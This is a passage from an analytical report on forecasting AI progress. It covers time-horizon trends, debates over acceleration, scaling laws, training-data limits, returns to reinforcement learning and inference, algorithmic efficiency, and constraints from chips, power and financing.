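For models released since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the revised ones, compared with about seven months for the whole period since 2019. The change of tasks therefore explains part of the faster pace, but most of it also appears on the old tasks. The Epoch index also began rising faster in 2024.

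The acceleration may have been a one-off step from reasoning models and reinforcement learning. When developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, it took up only a small part of training compute. If its share was 1%, a developer could increase it tenfold while adding only 9% to total training compute. The next tenfold increase would nearly double the total. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as total training compute, and progress would return to its old pace.

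Such a step would permanently lengthen horizons, even if growth later slowed. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would make horizons about 11 times as long as they would otherwise be. People who held this view expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures up to November 2026 don't show it, although Naam reports that the 80% horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

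Mythos raised the question of whether progress had accelerated a second time. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, but was roughly on trend when outsiders converted the score to Epoch's scale. He considers four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that make longer and longer tasks easier, and AI that speeds up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large, and Anthropic can't repeat that increase every two months.

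Todd also looks at revenue, where the total can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. If both companies kept growing at their own rates, combined growth would level off near tenfold a year.

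The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the answer depends on which models are included. In his view, the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the full set, including Anthropic's unreleased models, does not. The unreleased models are part of the evidence for METR's estimate that scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes this estimate in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A fair comparison dates every model the same way. Training ends before release, so dating only the newest models by the end of training would make the curve look steeper than it is.

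### The case for hyperbolic growth

Some people expect time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially. Todd describes a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A simple calculation shows how growth could speed up this way. An agent that makes an error at a fraction e of its steps has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps in a row without one. If e falls from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1% in successive years, that length rises from 17 steps to 23, 34 and 69. If the decline continues, the error rate reaches zero a year later and the length has no limit. This is hyperbolic growth, with a singularity at that date.

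If the error rate halves every year instead, the length only doubles every year. So the argument depends on errors falling by equal amounts each year rather than equal proportions, but the last errors in a system tend to be the hardest to remove. A reader of Todd's post also objected that junior software developers who can handle a task of several weeks can't necessarily plan a project that takes years as well as senior ones can. Longer tasks may therefore need different skills as well as fewer mistakes.

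Another argument is that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. But about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, so an AI that matched people could well have a finite 50% horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this dispute a serious weakness of forecasts built on time horizons. Different assumptions about whether growth will become faster than exponential lead to vastly different forecast dates.

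The remaining argument is the feedback loop that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which better AI speeds up AI research. This would make doubling times keep shrinking, which METR's public figures don't show yet. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the new tasks give about 110 days (3.6 months). The old and new tasks differ too much for the longer figure to show a slowdown, but so far the record looks more like a change from one exponential to a faster one. The best evidence for shrinking doubling times comes from inside Anthropic.

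### How forecasts have fared

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and different ways of averaging gave results from 58% to 84%.

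*AI 2027* was thus too fast about 2025, but later forecasts by the same forecasters were too slow. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Part of the shift also came from a lower requirement, because Opus 4.6 impressed him and he reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

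A larger revision followed in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The main reason for the revision was METR's investigation at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

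Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

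METR staff have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a staff member stopped expecting agents to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026 and guessed a horizon of over 100 hours. The horizon reported for Astra, a working week, lies between those two figures. METR's original forecast of a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 also looks late. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours by mid-2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and around the start of 2028 even if it doubled every seven months.

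Broader groups of forecasters expect much later dates, though those dates have moved closer too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work for the research organization RAND. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, estimates for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues caution that too few such forecasts have come due for anyone to know which forecasters to trust.

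*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a median year of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
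| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

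Definitions explain only part of the gap. The Superhuman AI Researcher needs to master only one field, so it could arrive long before the panel's general AI. But Lifland and colleagues also see a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and that target is at least as demanding as the panel's. Some of the remaining difference may be because the panel answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel's 2050 date also depends on how much harder whole occupations are than benchmarks.

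## How much capability each increase in computation buys

Past progress can't show where growth will stop, but much of it came from rising compute. Developers keep using more compute for pretraining (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and inference. In all three, each further unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Capability can keep growing exponentially only if compute and efficiency grow fast enough to make up for this.

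### The scaling law for pretraining

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. They run unfamiliar text through the model, note the probability it gives to each token (word fragment) that actually comes next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss means better prediction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

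L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, since nobody can always guess the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b the extra loss from limited text. The fit supplies the constants A and B and the exponents a and b, which set how fast each part shrinks. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

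Hoffmann's constants were somewhat off because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a chart and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team had used for its own model, Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows because a and b are nearly equal. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

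Starting from Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives these results:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Avoidable loss (L − E) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

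The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, and the second lowers it by 0.035. (With Hoffmann's constants, the reductions are 0.067 and 0.047.) The second increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first, so each additional FLOP lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much. The typical chance the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6% after the first increase and 15.2% after the second, with a ceiling of 16.2%.

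That ceiling is uncertain. The two sets of constants put E, the floor on loss, at 1.69 and 1.82, a gap larger than all the avoidable loss left after the first tenfold increase. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) shows that a fit can't settle the question, because a lower floor approached more slowly can match the same data as a higher floor approached faster. The exponents are just as sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to six models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Hoffmann's models had at most about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, so most of the table is extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of the data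 rather than universal theorems.

### From lower loss to useful work

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the avoidable loss shrinks by about a third every year and halves about every 20 months. Exponential growth in effective compute thus offsets diminishing returns, keeping the yearly percentage improvement constant even though each year's improvement takes ten times as much effective compute as the last.

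An exponentially shrinking error rate can produce exponentially growing task lengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rule that halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete in a row. If that error rate fell in proportion to the avoidable loss, time horizons would double every 20 months. The time horizons METR measures have doubled every seven months or faster, so better text prediction can't explain the whole trend. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must have contributed, or errors on the steps that matter must have fallen faster than the average loss.

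The same small improvement in loss can matter little for one task and a lot for another. Fogelson and colleagues approximate the chance that a whole answer is correct as e^(−lT), where l is the avoidable loss and T is the number of tokens in the answer. From the top of the table to the bottom, the chance of a correct answer rises from 85% to 96% for one token, from 21% to 63% for ten tokens, and from almost zero to 1% for 100 tokens. Halving a small error rate takes about 90 times as much compute with Hoffmann's constants, or about 50 times with the refitted ones.

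Real answers are less regular than this, because some tokens matter far more than others. The loss counts every token equally, including names and turns of phrase that have no bearing on whether a program runs. Post-training can also make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary web text. So the loss is good for monitoring a pretraining run but doesn't reliably show how useful the finished model will be.

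### How much text is left

The scaling law requires new text for every increase in compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that language models will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

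At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grew fourfold each year from early 2022, it would reach that level around the end of 2029. The amount of text needed rises only with the square root of compute, but at that growth rate, ten times as much text would postpone the limit by just over three years.

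Many developers will reach the limit sooner because they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training computation. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size matches its loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens, which is about 100 per parameter and 2.6 times as much text as Chinchilla used. Training takes 30% more computation, but each answer takes half as much, so the smaller model saves computation overall if it has many users.

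Developers can go over the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes the value of repetition with

D_eff = U + U · r · (1 − e^(−R/r))

where D_eff is the equivalent amount of new text, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and r about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes 10.6 times and 40 passes 15.2 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes this result as almost no harm up to four passes, useful gains up to about 16 and none after 40. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so developers can't multiply it by four.

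Too much repetition can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models trained on only 200 million tokens eventually lost accuracy with further passes, because they memorized their training text. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss only slightly, by less than 0.1, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. These models are tiny, but the results show that more compute can't simply replace missing text.

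Synthetic data may extend the supply of training text further. For example, a model can paraphrase existing text so that the next model trains on the same content in new words. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats both paraphrases and repeated passes over the same text as substitutes for new text, with an effectiveness that has to be measured. The bottleneck may be compute, data or model size, depending on the case.

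The text limit may matter less than the date suggests. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the refitted formula predicts an avoidable loss of only 0.023, a seventh of Chinchilla's. Enlarging the model indefinitely on the same text would lower this to 0.011. If the formula held that far, few gains from pretraining would remain by the time the text ran out. But 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the amount used in Hoffmann's largest experiments, and removing the last hundredths of loss may require learning the hardest and most useful things.

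### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers instead of ordinary text. Once it takes up a large share of training compute, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and find out only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt, because a failure that was nearly certain provides little information. A task that takes a million tokens still yields at most one bit. From charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, Ord estimated that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement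 learning produces the same gain as using 100 times as much for inference.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. If attempts became ten times as long every year, roughly in line with METR's latest trend, while compute grew fourfold, a developer could run only 40% as many attempts each year as the year before.

But some bits improve a model more than others. One bit about whether a whole proof works may help more than thousands of bits about how people phrase things online. Skills learned on short tasks can also carry over to long ones, so developers needn't train mainly on tasks at the edge of the model's abilities. They can also score intermediate steps to get more than one bit per attempt. And the o1 charts come from an early reasoning model on one mathematics competition, so they are weak evidence about later methods.

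New tasks also seem affordable. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested AI agents on writing training tasks for other models and found that a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including the cost of rejected ones. A million would cost roughly $5 million to $28 million, if the agents could keep producing tasks different enough to be worth training on. One agent, given more time, spent 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so returns hardly diminished over this range.

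Ord's argument gives a good reason to expect gains from reinforcement learning to slow eventually, but it doesn't establish when. The timing depends on what share of training compute reinforcement learning already uses, which the leading companies mostly don't disclose. METR's measurements show no slowdown so far.

### Longer reasoning and its cost

A trained model can also do better by reasoning for longer. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed agents that operate a computer, including one based on GPT-5.6 Luna. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, this agent scored 61.8%, 75.6% and 81.6% and took an average of 74, 119 and 161 seconds per task. The first 45 extra seconds added about 14 points, and the next 42 added six. Extra reasoning is wasted on tasks the model can already do with less. On five tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed at every setting, high effort used two and a half times as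 many tokens as low effort.

Another method is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues report that the chance p of at least one success in k attempts often follows

p = e^(−c/k^d)

where c and d are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. With c = 2.3 and d = 0.5, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Four attempts give 32%, 16 give 56%, 100 give 79% and 10,000 give 98%. This only helps when a reliable check exists. Without one, the user has 10,000 answers and no way of knowing which to trust.

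Longer time horizons may therefore partly reflect higher spending. Ord explains that if the length of tasks agents can complete triples each year and their running costs also triple, they stay as cheap relative to people as before. If costs rise faster than that, agents become more expensive relative to people even though they can complete longer tasks.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes that this is happening. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models improved. The cost per task has gone up because the tasks are longer.

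If the estimate is right, inference costs don't limit the use of agents on tasks like METR's. But half of the attempts fail, so a success takes two attempts on average. If one attempt costs 3% of what it would cost to have a person do the task, and checking it takes a tenth of the time the person would need, then a success costs 6% for inference plus 20% for checking. The agent is still much cheaper than the person, but most of the cost is human labor.

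### When an agent costs more than a person

An agent's low cost on tasks of one length doesn't show how much it can achieve with a large budget. METR (2026) therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

For example, suppose people achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,500 spent. An agent achieves 1% for its first $500, but only 0.2% more for the next $2,500. After $3,000 both have achieved 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. A sensible manager would switch from the agent to people after the first $500 and reach 1.2% for a total of $1,000, saving $2,000.

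METR suggests an analogy with apple-picking. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like a picker who soon takes the apples within reach and then has little left to pick. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because the second run looks for the same improvements.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, each 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. Agents then worked alone from a version that was already highly optimized, spending more than $10,000 in total. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. For comparison,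 people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of work.

METR published these results in July 2026 and didn't test the newest models of the time. Later that year, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research problems. The models and experts designed and interpreted the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. To reach the same result, the best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

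METR notes that its measure is not well defined if an agent does better than people at every budget, because the two curves then never cross. *TasteVal* suggests this may already be the case for some research problems. It doesn't show how fast agents have improved on NanoGPT, since the two studies used different problems as well as different models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. Neither study measured people working with AI, which is how most research is now done.

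### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Published estimates of the yearly reduction differ widely, from about threefold to 60-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold, using an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute and b the quality of its algorithms. The constant k says how much capability rises with compute alone. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each consisting of four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

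The result depends heavily on k, because if compute does little for capability, algorithms must account for more of the progress. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20-fold. The full range is from one (no gain) to 50. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for such an important number.

Other estimates measure different things. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how much compute a language model needs to reach a given loss. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold per year. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because a new model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one. The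 sixfold estimate excludes models trained that way, so it is a better guide to progress at the frontier, while Scher's figures are more useful for judging how soon others can follow.

Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that many improved algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Suppose that avoidable loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15 under an old recipe and −0.18 under a new one. If the new recipe is run with 1,000 times the compute at which the two perform equally well, the old one would need four times as much to match it. At 100,000 times, the old one would need ten times as much. The measured efficiency gain would therefore grow with scale, even if nobody had invented anything new.

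If compute stopped growing, this part of the yearly efficiency gain would disappear too. Researchers also need compute to find improvements. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost. Multiplying separate growth rates for compute and algorithms, as in the estimate of tenfold effective compute, therefore overlooks that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. AI systems that do research could find improvements faster, but they would also need compute for experiments.

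### Cheaper old capabilities, costlier new ones

Efficiency gains make existing capabilities cheaper, while developers spend more on each new frontier model. In the table below, a model costs $100 million to train today, and compute per dollar grows by 50% each year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost of an equally good model in two years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $4.9 million |
| 6 times | $1.2 million |
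| 16 times | $170,000 |
| 60 times | $12,000 |

Over the same two years, a frontier developer that increased its spending 2.5-fold a year would go from $100 million to $625 million. The same progress lets the low-cost developer save money and the frontier developer get more capability from a growing budget.

A better model does not necessarily cost more per task. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's performance on a test called Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task, partly because it wastes less work on approaches that fail. Mythos, by contrast, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Training budgets have risen steadily, but the price of a finished task depends on the model's size, how long it reasons and how often it fails.

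### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether the frontier developer's lead lasts depends on how one measures it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending keeps growing with one on a fixed budget. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, though more slowly, because chips and algorithms improve. The gap between the two eventually vanishes on measures with an upper limit, since both developers approach that limit, but it usually persists or grows on measures without one.

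In this invented example, the 50% time horizon starts at one hour for both the fixed budget and the frontier. Each year it doubles on the fixed budget and quadruples at the frontier. The success rates come from METR's curve with β = 1.

| Year | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks | Frontier success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 67% | 80% |
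| 2 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 64 hours | 89% | 98% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 4,096 hours | 98% | nearly 100% |

The gap in hours grows from two to more than 4,000, while the gap in success rates widens slightly and then shrinks to under two percentage points. By year six, employers have little reason to pay for the frontier model if they only need one-hour tasks done, but more reason than ever if they want to hand over whole projects.

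On an unbounded measure of capability, the frontier developer's lead closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index grows much faster, rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so on that index the frontier developer would keep pulling ahead.

The same reasoning applies to pretraining. The loss L can't fall below E, so each further increase in compute lowers it by less. But the avoidable loss, L − E, can keep halving without limit, and −log(L − E), which counts the halvings, rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. "Diminishing returns" is therefore the right description for someone who needs a fixed level of accuracy, but not for someone who values every halving of the error rate equally.

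Chess engines have already reached a practical limit. An engine running on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger one is no more useful for beating people, though engines may keep improving against each other for a long time.

*TasteVal* shows how much the choice of measure matters in current research. Since December 2025, the experimental compute that frontier models need to match experts has halved about every three months. The quality of the models' final results, relative to that of the experts, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The compute trend matters more to a company short of compute, while the quality trend matters more to one that wants the best possible result.

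Fogelson and colleagues make an argument about the long run and assume that efficiency gains spread. A company that keeps its best algorithms secret could hold its lead longer, even on a bounded measure. They also assume that frontier spending keeps growing exponentially, which it can do only while customers pay enough for the additional capability.

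## Chips, power, money and decisions to slow down

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and is now roughly 10,000 times as large as it was then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If that growth slowed, capability would improve more slowly too, unless faster progress in algorithms made up for it. Growth at this pace takes chips, electricity, buildings and money, and in 2026 it also came to depend on whether companies chose to keep going.

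### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The compute in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI found that, for large models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three factors multiply to 3.6, which is less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute over that period, because Epoch doesn't know all three numbers for every model.

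Training compute has grown even faster since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year over that period. If chip speed kept growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5-fold a year to account for the rest of the increase.

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than the 5-fold growth in compute, because a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If both trends continued for four more years, compute would grow 625-fold and costs about 150-fold.

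Developers now disclose so little that outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train the newest models. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in early 2025, is better documented. According to Epoch AI, xAI built a data center called Colossus, with over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to train it. Running that many chips for two months at 30% of their peak speed gives about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, though the real run may have been longer. A run 625 times as large, lasting nine months, would need the equivalent of about 14 million H100s. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million.

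The cost looks just as steep. If a run costs $1 billion today, one 150 times as expensive would cost $150 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. If that continued for four more years, it would reach about $4 trillion a year. That would easily cover a $150 billion run, but it would equal between 3% and 4% of what the world now produces in a year.

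### How long a run can last

The growth in run length will probably end first. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An early start gives the run more time but ties it to older chips and algorithms. In a simple version of this trade-off, L is the length of the run in years, g is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve, and the useful compute is proportional to

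L · e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Then g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. At the current rate, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, which is one of the estimates in the previous section, the best length is under six months and runs will reach it sooner.

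Once training runs stop getting longer, compute per run grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Over four years, it grows about 160-fold instead of 625-fold.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant, and the data don't yet include Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin.

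Training runs can grow faster than chip supply for a while because each one uses only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the share at about 2.5% while a run is in progress. If total installed capacity triples every year, as it did in 2025, and the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year without getting longer, its share reaches 19% after four years. If capacity grows only 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch projects, the share reaches 56%, leaving 44% for everything else, including other companies' training and serving customers.

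The leading companies have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic, for example, has rented all of the original Colossus data center from its competitor xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. Once the two companies can't increase their share any further, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

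In 2025, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited chip production more than the supply of processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024.

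Output can still jump when a new design arrives. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This is only one quarter from one supplier, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it does explain why chip supply grows unevenly and why a slow half-year before a new generation is weak evidence of a ceiling.

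### Power and construction times

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes.) OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the company and its partners have to add about ten in two years, at an up-front cost of roughly $38 billion per gigawatt.

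Power needs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch's *AI in 2030* puts the growth in frontier AI's power demand at 2.1-fold a year, or about 19-fold in four years. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and 19 times that would be almost six gigawatts. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have about that much in total by the end of 2026. Splitting a training run across several data centers would ease the strain on any one part of the grid.

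The world generates plenty of electricity for AI data centers, which would use only about 1.2% of it by 2030 even on these trends. The hard part is getting several hundred megawatts to one place. When Anthropic needed 1.43 gigawatts for a new group of data centers, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack divided the load among five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a site with a large grid connection, finished connection work and permits isn't interchangeable with an empty field. Working with several developers who already had such sites was faster than waiting for one company to prepare them all.

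Projects also take longer to complete as they get bigger. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times:

| What a company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
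| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A company that quadruples its compute every year and needs two years to build a data center must now order 16 times the compute it has. If it also needs a new chip factory that takes four years to build, somebody has to commit to 256 times the company's current compute before knowing whether customers will want it.

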